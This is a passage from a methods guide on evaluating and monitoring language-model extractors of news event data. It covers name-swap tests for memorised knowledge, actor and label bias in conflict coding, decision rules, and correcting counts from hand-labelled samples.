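Neither model can remember the events of late 2026, so the 7-point gain on those articles comes from better reading. The extra 3 points on the 2024 articles are a rough estimate of what memory adds and, like any small difference between cells, have a wide margin of error. The old model's scores also show that the later articles are about 2 points harder. To be able to repeat this comparison, the team should choose an open model as the old one and save a copy.

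## Finding out whether prior knowledge overrides the article

A closed-book probe can show that a model remembers where a ferry sank, but not whether it would record that place if the article named a different one. To find out, a tester has to make the article contradict what the model remembers. The usual method is a name swap, which replaces a name or other fact in the article so that the right answer changes.

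### Changing one fact

This story is invented, but suppose it describes a disaster that newspapers around the world covered in 2023:

> The ferry Halden sank off Port Selm on Sunday night, killing 31 people, the Marovian coastguard said. The captain, Tomas Reve, survived. Fishermen from Port Selm pulled 60 passengers from the water, and the Selm hospital treated 14 of them for hypothermia.

The tester wants to know whether the extractor takes the place from the article. The test has five steps:

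1. Choose a fact that the article states and the model probably remembers, in this case the place. A closed-book question can confirm that the model answers "Port Selm" without the article.
2. Choose a replacement of the same type. An invented harbour town, Dorvane, will do. An inland town would make the story impossible.
3. Replace every mention, including "the Selm hospital", the headline and any captions. Leave the ship, the captain and the death toll alone so that the model can still recognise the event.
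4. Ask someone who doesn't know the event to read the new version and say where the ferry sank. If they hesitate between two places, fix the text.
5. Run the extractor on both versions with the same prompt. Sort its answers to the new version into the new fact, the original fact and anything else.

If the extractor returns "Dorvane", the place came from the article, whereas "Port Selm" probably came from memory. Here are invented results for 200 articles.

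| Version | Place given in the article | Original place, from memory | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 176 | (same answer) | 24 |
| Swapped | 119 | 57 | 24 |

The model returned the original place for 28.5% of the swapped articles. If its memory is 95% accurate on a closed-book probe, it answered from memory for 0.285/0.95 = 30% of these articles. Using 0.30 as q in the earlier formula for the score gives a reading accuracy of 0.85.

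The model may also return the original answer because the tester missed a mention of the place or because another detail gives it away. The tester can check for this by running a model released before the disaster. That model can't remember the event, so if it also answers "Port Selm", the text still contains a clue. Guessing is a bigger problem for event types. If the tester turns a peaceful protest into a riot, a model that calls most things peaceful protests will often return the original label without remembering anything.

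A strong model may recognise the disaster and treat "Dorvane" as a misprint. The prompt should therefore tell the extractor to record what the article states, even if it seems wrong. The tester can run the swaps with and without this instruction to see whether it helps.

Unedited articles can also conflict with what a model learned in training. An early report of a disaster, for example, may give a lower death toll than the later figure the model learned. A team can collect early reports of well-known events and count how often the extractor returns the later figure. This method avoids having to check whether an edit spoiled an article, but it can only test facts that tend to change, such as death tolls and the names of suspects.

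### Choosing the replacement

Changing one fact in an article shows whether the model follows the article or its memory when they disagree. Replacing every name measures how well the model reads when it can't easily recognise the event. The results of both tests depend on which replacements the tester chooses.

| Replacement | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | PLACE-1 | Has no memories attached | Looks unlike news and hides details such as sex and nationality |
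| Invented name | Dorvane | Reads like news | Has no entry in any database of places or actors |
| Obscure real name | A small fishing port | Has a database entry | The model may know more about it than expected |
| Famous real name | Rotterdam | Creates a strong conflict | Brings its own associations |

Invented names that suit the country are a sensible default for most fields. Entity linking needs obscure real names, because the extractor has to find a matching entry in the knowledge base. Each name should have the same replacement throughout the article, and people who shared a surname should still share one.

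### Early tests with new names

*How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (Wang, Hooi and colleagues, 2023) ran a test of this kind on two relation extractors, and both did badly. It used TACRED, a collection of sentences in which the extractor has to identify the relation, such as parent and child, between two marked items. The 15,509 test sentences have only 420 different subjects, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 sentences. In more than 70% of the sentences, a model could find the right relation from the marked items alone.

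Wang and colleagues replaced the names of people and organisations with random names of the same type from Wikipedia, and report that F1 fell by 30% to 50%. The extractor LUKE dropped from 72.7 to 45.0, and another, IRE, dropped from 74.6 to 49.3.

These are worst-case figures, because the program kept trying new names, up to 200, until the extractor gave a wrong answer. If a random name misled the extractor only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 200 names would mislead it would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The test therefore shows how often a misleading name can be found, which is very different from how often a new name in the news will cause an error.

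Wang and colleagues also trained a version of IRE that was given only the type of each name, such as "person". It scored 61.3 on the swapped sentences, 12 points more than the version given the names, so some of the new names must have misled the extractor as well as removing a clue. In a sentence about a loan, for example, the replacements were the American Association of University Women and Willingboro Chapter, and LUKE wrongly labelled the relation between them "members". However, the search for misleading names exaggerates the 12-point difference too.

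McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, found a related weakness in three large language models. They gave the models pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied the second. "India exports tons of rice" implies "India exports rice", and the same is true of any other country and crop, so changing the names should make no difference. But it lowered recall, the share of true implications that the models recognised.

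| Names in the statements | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| Placeholders | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Rare real names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Common real names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models did worse with common names than with rare ones. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more often a name appears in a model's training data, the worse the model draws new inferences about it. Implausible test statements may explain part of the difference. One of their swaps produced "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith", and a model trained on text about Finland might reject any conclusion about Helsinki's apple exports. That would still be prior knowledge interfering with the task, but a more plausible pair would have made a better test.

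In a third study from the same year, replacing every name with a code such as "Entity62" had almost no effect. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang (2023), in *Document-Level In-Context Few-Shot Relation Extraction via Pre-Trained Language Models*, describe a system that shows a model similar texts with their relations before asking it to extract relations from a new text. With the names replaced, F1 fell from 72.9 to 70.5 for GPT-JT, a small open model, and from 80.2 to 79.7 for GPT-3.5. The system can process whole documents, but this test used single sentences.

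The average change was small, but the changes for some relations were larger. With GPT-JT, F1 rose by 12 points for where people live and fell by 11 for where places are located. The sentences probably contain fewer clues to where a place is located, since "Austin, Texas" is clear to anyone who knows the names but "Entity3, Entity9" could mean many things.

The results from Ozyurt and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are compatible. A code has none of the potentially misleading associations that a real name may have. The examples in the prompt also contained codes, so the model could learn from them how to handle codes, and nobody searched for the codes that would reduce accuracy the most.

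### Anonymised text in newer studies

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, though it is about privacy rather than memory. It tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without names. A program replaced each name with a numbered placeholder and restored the names in the model's answers before scoring. None of the benchmarks is an extraction task, but RGB comes close because its questions are about supplied documents. These are three of the models' scores before and after anonymisation.

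| Benchmark | Names per question | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (supplied documents) | 79 | 0.80 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.34 | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 67 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 3 | 0.88 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 13 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.69 → 0.74 |

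RGB and MuSR both contain many names, but only the RGB scores fell sharply. The anonymising program may be part of the cause. It finds a little over 91% of names, and an RGB question contains 35 different names on average, so about three would stay visible. If the program hides a name in the question but misses it in a document, the model can't connect the two. A model that answers with a real name or a garbled placeholder may also lose credit for a correct answer.

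The rise on TruthfulQA is more suggestive. Deußer and colleagues think some names trigger false associations, which the models avoid when the names are hidden.

They also conclude that more capable models rely more on names, because Qwen's average score fell by 6.9 points and that of Teuken, the weakest model, by only 2.3. But Teuken started from a much lower average. Relative to their original averages, Qwen's score fell by about 10% and Teuken's by about 8%, and well over half of Qwen's fall comes from RGB.

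The type of mask made a clear difference. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 when every city became "[CITY]", and 0.52 when every name became the same "redacted" mark. With the last two masks, the model can no longer tell one person or place from another. Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help.

Anonymising a text can also make models follow it more closely. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane, 2025) gave open models a conversation and a set of facts to use in the next reply. All seven models used the facts more faithfully when codes replaced the names. An F1 score for faithfulness rose from 85.2 to 91.2 for QwQ, a reasoning model, but by only 0.3 points for the smallest DeepSeek model.

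In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same text, one with the original names and one with the names replaced by codes such as "PERSON184". They then trained every model further on examples of each task before testing it. The table shows the accuracy of their 1.7-billion-parameter models whose initial training used 20 billion tokens.

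| Task | Trained with names | Trained with codes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (LAMA, no passage) | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD, no passage) | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| Answering questions (SQuAD, with the passage) | 49.8 | 56.7 |

The model trained with codes had almost no factual knowledge about named people and places, but it answered questions about a passage better than the ordinary model did. In small models, at least, understanding a passage doesn't seem to depend on prior knowledge of the people and places in it.

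The codes may also have made the reading task easier. "PERSON184" shows that the name belongs to a person, which leaves only a few possible answers in the passage to a "who" question. Cohen and colleagues used codes in the test passages as well, so the two models didn't read the same text. Today's leading models are also much larger than the ones tested, and none of these tests involved extracting records from news.

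### Lost memory or lost information?

The main objection to all these tests is that names carry information a reader needs. When Deußer and colleagues anonymised a question about what causes a solar eclipse, their program replaced the Earth and the Sun with placeholders. For another question, about whether the euro had risen, it hid both exchange rates. Nobody could answer these questions reliably, so the models' errors on them are not evidence of memorisation.

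Swaps with real names can do similar damage. One of Wang and colleagues' sentences is about a mother and her murdered daughter, who shared a surname. The swap renamed them Sanju Yadav and Matti Koistinen, which makes them look less like mother and daughter because the surnames differ and Matti is a man's name in Finland. LUKE then failed to identify them as parent and child, although the text still calls one the other's mother.

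A name in a news story may show which country the story is about, whether an armed group belongs to the government, or which of two men called Reve was the captain. Swapping names can therefore reduce accuracy because the article loses information, because the model can no longer use what it remembers about the original name, or both. Several controls help to separate these causes.

The simplest test is to count how often the model returns the original fact after it has been swapped for another in the article. A model that lacks information can answer "unknown" or guess, but it rarely gives an original fact such as "Port Selm" when the article no longer mentions it. The test works only if the event is still recognisable after the swap.

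When the tester replaces all the names, human labelers can serve as a baseline for the model. Someone who doesn't know the events labels the original articles, and someone else labels the swapped versions. If their agreement with the reference labels is 92% on the originals and 88% on the swapped versions, a 4-point drop in the model's score is not evidence that it relied on memory, because the human score fell by the same amount.

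The tester can also compare old stories with stories about events after the model's release, replacing the names in both, as in this invented example.

| Events | Real names | Invented names | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| After the model's release | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 |

Memory can't explain the 4-point fall for new events, so that fall is roughly the effect of the lost information. The other 3 points for known events are an estimate of what memory added, assuming the names are equally informative in both groups. Measuring a difference this small also takes many articles.

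A fourth control compares cases in which memory would give the right answer with cases in which it would give the wrong one. Losing information should lower scores in both groups, whereas losing memory should lower them in the first and raise them in the second. To make this comparison, McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether the conclusion was true, without showing it the statement the conclusion was supposed to follow from. This table gives the models' scores, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

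| Model | Names | Memory points to the right answer | Memory points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Original | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| LLaMA | Placeholders | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | Original | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Placeholders | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | Original | 79.1 | 31.5 |
| PaLM | Placeholders | 58.1 | 46.6 |

With placeholders, all three models did worse where memory had been helping and better where it had been misleading them. Lost information can't explain the improvement, so this result is much stronger evidence that the models relied on memory than a drop in the average score would be. The models are old, but an extraction team could test a current one the same way, by asking it questions about each article without showing it the text, then grouping the articles by whether its answers match the text.

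The team should also measure how often harmless edits change the answer. For example, replacing "said" with "stated" shouldn't change the facts a model extracts about a ferry disaster. If such edits change 5% of the answers and a name swap changes 6%, the swap gives almost no evidence that prior knowledge overrides the article.

### Assumptions about armed groups and governments

Even if an event isn't in a model's training data, earlier reports about the people involved can influence how the model labels it. For example, a model trained on many reports of a militia attacking villages may label the militia's next battle as an attack on civilians. A closed-book question about the battle wouldn't reveal this influence, because the battle itself isn't in the training data.

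In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) looked for such assumptions in ACLED records from Nigeria and Cameroon. They sampled 1,000 events from each country, half involving state forces and half other groups. The models read short descriptions written by ACLED's coders, rather than news articles, and sorted the events into six types.

They tested four small open models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They also trained two models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on 81,104 African events from ACLED. The two models trained on ACLED events were right 94% to 97% of the time, and the four open models were right 62% to 79% of the time.

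The untrained models tended to mistake battles for violence against civilians. In Cameroon, Gemma did this with 62 of 339 battles (18.3%) but never labelled any of the 362 attacks on civilians as a battle. The share of battles mislabelled this way fell to 6.5% with three examples in the prompt, but was 10.0% with five. The trained models made few errors in either direction.

Muki and Owolabi report that models treated the actions of state forces in Nigeria as legitimate 36.5% more often than those of other groups, in "identical tactical contexts". The closest figure in their results is for Llama, which labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 36.4 percentage points less often than events involving other groups. For the trained models, the difference was about 31 points. But these figures compare different events, so they don't support the word "identical", and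 they don't account for whether each label was right. If insurgents in the sample attacked civilians more often than soldiers did, a perfect model would show a difference too.

At least 25 points of AfroConfliBERT's 30.7-point difference between the two groups must already be in ACLED's own labels. The model got about 28 of the 1,000 Nigerian events wrong. With 500 events in each group, those errors could shift the difference by at most 28/500, or 5.6 points.

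A fairer comparison uses only events that ACLED labels as violence against civilians. In Nigeria, Mistral recognised such attacks 22.5 points less often when state forces were involved, and OLMo 12.5 points less often, while Llama showed no difference. In Cameroon, OLMo recognised attacks by state forces 8.9 points more often. Some models therefore seem to treat state forces differently, but not always in their favour. The events still differ, however, and descriptions of attacks by soldiers may be less explicit.

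A swap is the only one of these tests that holds the event constant. Muki and Owolabi replaced the actors in descriptions from Cameroon, for example changing "Police" to "Unidentified Armed Group". These swaps changed between 0% and 13.3% of labels, depending on the model. Neutral edits, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday", changed between 0% and 26.7%. No model's labels changed significantly more often after actor swaps than after neutral edits. But each model was tested on only about 45 actor swaps and 15 neutral edits, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

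Replacing the police with an unidentified group can change the correct label, because under ACLED's rules a battle involves organised armed groups, and an unidentified group may not qualify. It is safer to replace a named army with a named rebel force of similar size, provided that the codebook would treat the event in the same way. The tester should also record the direction of each change, not just the number of changes. Ten changed labels show no sign of bias if five move from battle to violence against civilians and five move the other way.

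Loaded language had a clearer effect than the actors' names. Adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian descriptions changed 21.1% of the labels, while neutral edits changed 4.4%. The word adds some information, since it implies that the victims weren't fighting. But an extractor this sensitive to wording could classify the same raid differently depending on which newspaper reported it.

### Party names

A political party's name can influence labels in the same way, particularly when they require a judgement, such as whether a crowd was violent or a statement was hostile. To test for this, a team takes real sentences in which the party's identity shouldn't affect the answer, such as "Supporters of the party pushed through a police line". It makes three versions of each, with a left-wing party, a right-wing party and the placeholder "Party A".

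The parties have to be real, because a model has no learned associations with an invented one. They should also be of similar size and from the same country. The tester should leave out sentences that would make no sense coming from one of the parties, and check that the codebook doesn't require the party's identity.

Suppose that in 12 of 200 sentences, the model answers "riot" only when the right-wing party is named, and in 3 only when the left-wing party is named. If the names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of a bias. The placeholder helps show whether the model is harsher on one party or more lenient on the other, but not which label is right, so people should label the sentences with the party names hidden.

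### Relying on the names of labels

Label names also bring in prior knowledge. He and colleagues' test with label names alone showed that a model can achieve much of its accuracy without definitions. This is harmless unless the codebook uses a word in an unusual sense.

Tai and Li include a test for this in their codebook audit. They replace all the label names with codes such as "L001", leave the definitions unchanged and run the model again. For each class, they calculate

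effect of the name = F1 with the real name − F1 with the code

A positive result means the name helped the model match the reference labels, and a negative one suggests the name misled it.

In the dataset on political violence in Pakistan, the model did better on the class "Other" when the codebook included that name. The name probably supplied some of the meaning missing from the vague original definition. In the codebook on European Union summits, replacing the names made little difference. Tai and Li therefore kept the names in both codebooks.

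A drop in accuracy with codes can therefore mean that the definitions are incomplete, just as a drop with anonymised articles can mean that the text has lost information. People can check whether the definitions are at fault by labelling a sample with the coded version of the codebook. If they also have trouble, the definitions need work.

Replacing a label with a code removes the model's assumptions about the word. To find out whether those assumptions would override a written rule, the team also needs articles on which the rule and the word's ordinary meaning give different answers. For example, ACLED doesn't count hunger strikes as protests. The team can collect 50 reports of hunger strikes and run the extractor on them twice, once with the label "protest" and once with "L001". If it wrongly records 30 of them as protests with the word and 5 with the code, the word's ordinary meaning is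 overriding the definition. Tai and Li cite a 2026 study by Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, which found that a model's existing concepts can limit how far written definitions change its labels.

If the word overrides the definition, the team can use the codes in production and have a program translate them back into names. The team should first check accuracy on the other classes, because codes may lower it where the ordinary meaning of the name was helping. A more specific name, such as "street demonstration" instead of "protest", may fix the errors on hunger strikes without lowering accuracy elsewhere.

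## Deciding whether to use the extractor, correcting its errors and monitoring it

After testing its extractor, a team has a score for each language, outlet and period, and must decide where to use the extractor. It should write the rule for that decision before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is tempting to set the required score at whatever the extractor achieved.

### From scores to a decision

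The bar depends on what the records are for. Suppose a team wants to publish monthly counts of protests and battles, and decides that it can accept errors in up to a quarter of the records for any one field. Its rule could be:

- Use the extractor for a field if the whole 95% interval for its accuracy lies above 0.75.
- Reject it for that field if the whole interval lies below 0.75.
- Restrict it if the interval includes 0.75, so that a person checks each record before publication.

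Here are the invented scores from the earlier eight-cell grid, now with 400 labelled articles per cell and a column for the other fields.

| Cell | Event type accuracy | 95% interval | Other fields that fail | Decision on event type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English daily, 2019 | 0.88 | 0.84–0.91 | none | use |
| English agency, 2019 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.93 | none | use |
| Arabic daily, 2019 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | deaths (0.64) | use |
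| Arabic agency, 2019 | 0.82 | 0.78–0.85 | none | use |
| English daily, 2025 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.87 | actors (0.61) | use |
| English agency, 2025 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.89 | actors (0.58) | use |
| Arabic daily, 2025 | 0.76 | 0.72–0.80 | actors (0.55) | restrict |
| Arabic agency, 2025 | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 | actors (0.49), place (0.66) | reject |

The average over the eight cells is 0.82, with a margin of about 1 point. A team that looked only at this average would have approved the extractor everywhere, including for the Arabic agency's current stories. It would also have missed that the actors field fails in every 2025 cell. People will therefore have to identify the actors, even in English stories.

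The 2019 rows are relevant only to the archive. They are weak evidence of accuracy on next month's news, because new actors will have appeared and the model may have been trained on text about some of the 2019 events.

Labelling more articles rarely settles whether a borderline cell passes. If the extractor's true accuracy on the Arabic daily is 0.76, the team would need about 7,000 labelled articles to show that it is above 0.75, so checking the records is probably less work. A second sample makes more sense for the Arabic agency. Its score is the lowest of eight, and the lowest score is often partly due to chance. The top of its interval is also only just below the 0.75 threshold. If another 400 articles give a similar score, the team can reject the extractor there with more confidence.

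The bar should be higher wherever one type of event dominates, because the majority-class baseline is higher there too.

### How a drop in recall looks like a drop in protests

An extractor that passes this test can still produce a false trend. Suppose 1,000 protests take place in each of two years. The extractor finds 90% of them in the first year and 75% in the second, and never records a protest that didn't happen. Its count falls 17%, from 900 to 750, although the number of protests hasn't changed. If protests had risen to 1,200 in the second year, the extractor would have found 900 in both years and hidden the increase.

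A consistently worse extractor would do better here. With a recall of 0.75 in both years, it would count 750 protests each time, which is too low but gives the right trend. More generally,

recorded events = true events × recall / precision

If precision and recall both fell from 0.90 to 0.75, the count would be 1,000 in both years, because the number of false records would equal the number of missed events. The trend would be right, but a quarter of the second year's records would be wrong. Researchers can therefore measure a trend if the ratio of recall to precision stays steady, but they need both to be high to list individual events reliably.

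Teams often check only precision, because they can do that by reading a few hundred of the extractor's records. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) gives an example from outside news of what such a check can miss. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not. It labelled under 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, so it would have passed a precision check, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to find jobs that mentioned remote work at the top of a short advertisement and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long one. The jobs it missed were usually better paid. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than others with the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction with hand labels.

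When Farahat kept the same number of misses but chose them at random, about two thirds of the error disappeared. Labelling more advertisements with the same model would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong answer. A news extractor could have the same problem if it found protests in short agency reports but missed them in long features. Regions that mainly get agency coverage would then look more restless than they are.

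### Terrorism counts and other comparisons

Errors that mostly go in one direction add up in a running total. In *ConfliBERT*, Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 37,709 short descriptions of attacks from 2017 to 2020, taken from the Global Terrorism Database, in which human coders record the type of each attack. ConfliBERT, a small model trained on conflict texts and then on the database's earlier entries, had an accuracy of 0.90. Three general models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, without this training, scored between 0.52 and 0.74.

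All three general models recorded too few bombings. They also miscounted the rarest types of attack, such as hijackings, recording too many of some and too few of others. A researcher who used these counts to study when terrorists changed tactics could have mistaken a model's errors for a real change.

A nearly correct total number of labels doesn't show that the labels themselves are correct. Meta's Llama 3.1 assigned only 3% fewer labels than the human coders but gave the correct set of labels for just 32% of the attacks.

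These models are now old. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the test with three current low-cost models. The most accurate, a commercial model called JEV, beat the general models from 2024 but did worse than ConfliBERT. The prompt gave only the names of the attack types, and the test didn't include the strongest current models, which would probably do better with a full codebook.

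Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions in comparisons between groups of texts. They treated the result of a significance test on human labels as the truth. GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall risk, reported a difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Even when it got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change can move a result across the significance threshold.

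High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion in half of the comparisons. Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A team should therefore choose its model and prompt by their scores on labelled articles before it looks at the trend it wants to study.

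### Four remedies and what they cost

At the batch price that Denney and DiGiuseppe give for GPT-6 Luna, classifying all 37,709 attacks would now cost about 70 cents, so most of the cost of any remedy is human time. This table assumes that a coder needs ten minutes for a full event record and one minute to decide whether an article reports a protest.

| Remedy | Human work | What it can fix | What it leaves |
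|---|---|---|---|
| Local examples in the prompt | Five articles, about an hour | Output format, local meaning of a label | Unfamiliar actors |
| Training on target articles | 200 to 1,000 articles, 33 to 167 hours | Event types, familiar actors | New actors |
| Checking a weak cell | Every record, for as long as the project runs | Wrong records | Missed events |
| Correction from a hand-labelled sample | 600 yes-or-no labels per period, 10 hours | Totals and trends | Wrong individual records |

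Adding local examples to the prompt is worth trying first because it takes little effort, but the evidence that it closes gaps between languages is weak. The team should score the new prompt on articles that aren't among those examples.

Training costs more and has diminishing returns. In the LEMONADE tests by Semnani and colleagues, training on 1% to 5% of the articles (214 to 1,007) roughly matched the best zero-shot system, and adding the other 20,000 or so raised the score by only another 13 points. The zero-shot system used GPT-4o, so a team would probably need to train on more than 214 articles to match a current model. Even for the languages and fields with good scores, Semnani and colleagues recommend using models to "augment (but not replace)" manual monitoring.

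Human checking makes most sense where the extractor is weakest. Muki and Owolabi found that the four untrained models they tested were 4 to 10 points less accurate on events in Cameroon than on events in Nigeria. They call for human oversight that reflects how difficult each region is.

But checking the extractor's records can't recover the events it missed, and it can make a trend less accurate. If the extractor from the recall example also records 90 false protests each year, its count falls from 990 to 840, or 15%. If people check every record and delete the false ones, the count falls from 900 to 750, or 17%. To find missed events, the checkers would also have to read some of the articles in which the extractor found nothing.

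Audits of event databases can have the same limitation. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a careful audit in which six research assistants searched for events themselves and reviewed 856 that a model had recorded. The sample included only pairs of countries in years with events, so, as the study acknowledges, it is weaker evidence of the full database's accuracy.

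### Correcting a total from a random sample

If people need a reliable total rather than a reliable list, a modest random sample can correct it. Suppose the team has 10,000 articles from each year, with at most one protest per article and no two articles about the same protest. The extractor flags some of the articles as reporting a protest. Each year, coders read 200 randomly chosen flagged articles and 400 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The corrected total is

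flagged articles × share that are right + unflagged articles × share that report a protest

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged articles | 990 | 840 |
| Right, out of 200 checked | 182 | 179 |
| Unflagged articles | 9,010 | 9,160 |
| Protests found in 400 checked | 4 | 11 |
| Corrected total | 991 | 1,004 |
| Margin of error | about 96 | about 151 |

For the second year, the calculation is 840 × 0.895 + 9,160 × 0.0275 = 1,004. The true total is 1,000 in both years, so the correction removes the false decline.

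The corrected totals are still uncertain. They rise by 13 protests from the first year to the second, with a margin of error of about 179, so the true change could be anything from a 17% fall to a 19% rise. The correction shows that the decline in the raw totals isn't evidence that protests fell, but a real fall is still possible.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unflagged articles. In the second year, each missed protest that a coder finds represents about 23 articles. The team can reduce the margin of error by splitting the unflagged articles into those that contain words such as "march" or "strike" and those that don't, reading more of the first group and weighting the results accordingly. For a related correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, labelling a small pilot sample and then putting more of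 the remaining work where it will reduce the uncertainty most.

The extractor still reduces the margin. If the team ignored it and labelled 600 random articles from the second year, the margin would be about 240 instead of 151.

The coders shouldn't know what result the team expects. In Farahat's study, a reader's labels changed with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible as when it was hidden, though the difference could be due to chance. To compare two years, the team should mix articles from both and hide the dates where it can.

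### When the correction fails

The sample has to come from the articles whose total the team wants to correct. If it comes from another period or outlet, the shares in the table may no longer apply. One alternative is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate, 1% in this example, is the share of protest-free articles that the extractor flags. For the second year, the formula gives (0.084 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.10, or 1,000 protests.

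Lee and colleagues recommend this formula because it can remain unbiased when the hand-labelled sample has a different mix from the target articles, while other common corrections become biased. If protests doubled to 2,000 and the extractor's recall stayed at 0.90, the formula would give the correct total using the first year's error rates, whereas reusing the first year's shares from the table would give about 1,800.

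However, the formula works only if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. If the team applies the first year's recall of 0.90 to the second year, it gets (0.084 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.083, which again shows a false 17% decline. Transfer tests often find that recall drops, so a team can't rely on error rates measured in the source setting.

Rare events are also hard to measure accurately. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe Pinterest's method for estimating how often its users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of the content users see breaks a rule and the false alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the model's flags are wrong. Measuring a rate that low would take thousands of hand labels. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the correction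 once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the protest example, the false alarm rate of 0.01 is slightly more than a tenth of the measured share of 0.084, so they would apply it.

The formula is also unstable for a weak extractor. If recall is 0.30 and the false alarm rate is 0.20, the team divides by the difference, 0.10, and a 1-point error in the flagged share becomes a 10-point error in the result.

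Baumann and colleagues tested two methods that correct for a model's errors by combining its labels with a hand-labelled sample. Both substantially reduced false findings, one of them to the intended 5%, but they also missed more real differences than uncorrected labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20% on average. A team that can collect that many labels and has only one comparison to make may not need the extractor for it.

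Finally, a corrected total doesn't show which records are wrong, so a map of protests drawn from them would still have the same false points and gaps.

### A monthly routine

Pinterest's system has run every day for more than a year, and a news team can copy much of it on a smaller scale. Dobi and colleagues send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and regularly retest the model on refreshed sets of expert labels. They keep the model version fixed where they can and relabel older content when a rule changes, so that results stay comparable over time.

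A monthly version for news could have five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of about 100 articles from each language and outlet in use, including both flagged and unflagged ones.
2. Have coders label them without seeing the extractor's answers, then score each field and correct the monthly total.
3. Rerun a fixed set of older labelled articles to check whether the model itself has changed.
4. Track some figures that need no labels, such as the share of each event type, the share of empty fields and the share of actors with no match in the database.
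5. Set aside some of the newly labelled articles for future tests.

The team should set its alarm thresholds according to the size of drop its samples can detect. If accuracy is near 0.80, comparing two months with 100 articles each will detect a drop of about 16 points four times out of five. Comparing two quarters with 300 articles each will detect a drop of about 9 points equally often. A monthly alarm set at 5 points would mostly go off because of noise.

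When monitoring raises an alarm, a team should check its data before announcing that anything in the world has changed. At Pinterest, staff first rerun the labelling on the same items and send experts those that most affect the estimate. A news team whose count of protests doubles in a month could likewise read the new records from the outlet that contributed most to the rise.

Checking extractions from last month's news against an existing database is risky, because the database may be incomplete. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) cites earlier research that found reporting delays vary with an event's place and type, the actors and the source. A correctly extracted event could therefore be counted as false because the database doesn't include it yet, and this could happen more often in some regions than in others.

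### When to test again

Some changes call for a new test without waiting for the monthly results.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run the old and new versions on the same labelled articles, and process a stretch of older news with both |
| New outlet | Treat it as a new cell and label a sample before adding its records |
| New conflict | Label a separate sample of its stories and add its actors to the database |
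| Changed codebook or prompt | Relabel the test articles if the rules changed, then rerun the extractor on them and on older news |

Adding an outlet also raises the count by itself, because the new outlet reports events that the others left out. The team should keep one series based on a fixed list of outlets, even if it also publishes one that uses every source.

Even a small edit to the prompt justifies a test. In the experiment by He and colleagues, changing only the order of the codebook entries altered about a fifth of the answers.

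To test a new model, the team needs labelled articles that the model can't have learned from, which is why the team sets some aside each month. It should keep these articles and their labels offline and out of prompts and training sets. If the team saves 50 a month, it will have 300 after six months, enough for a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.80.

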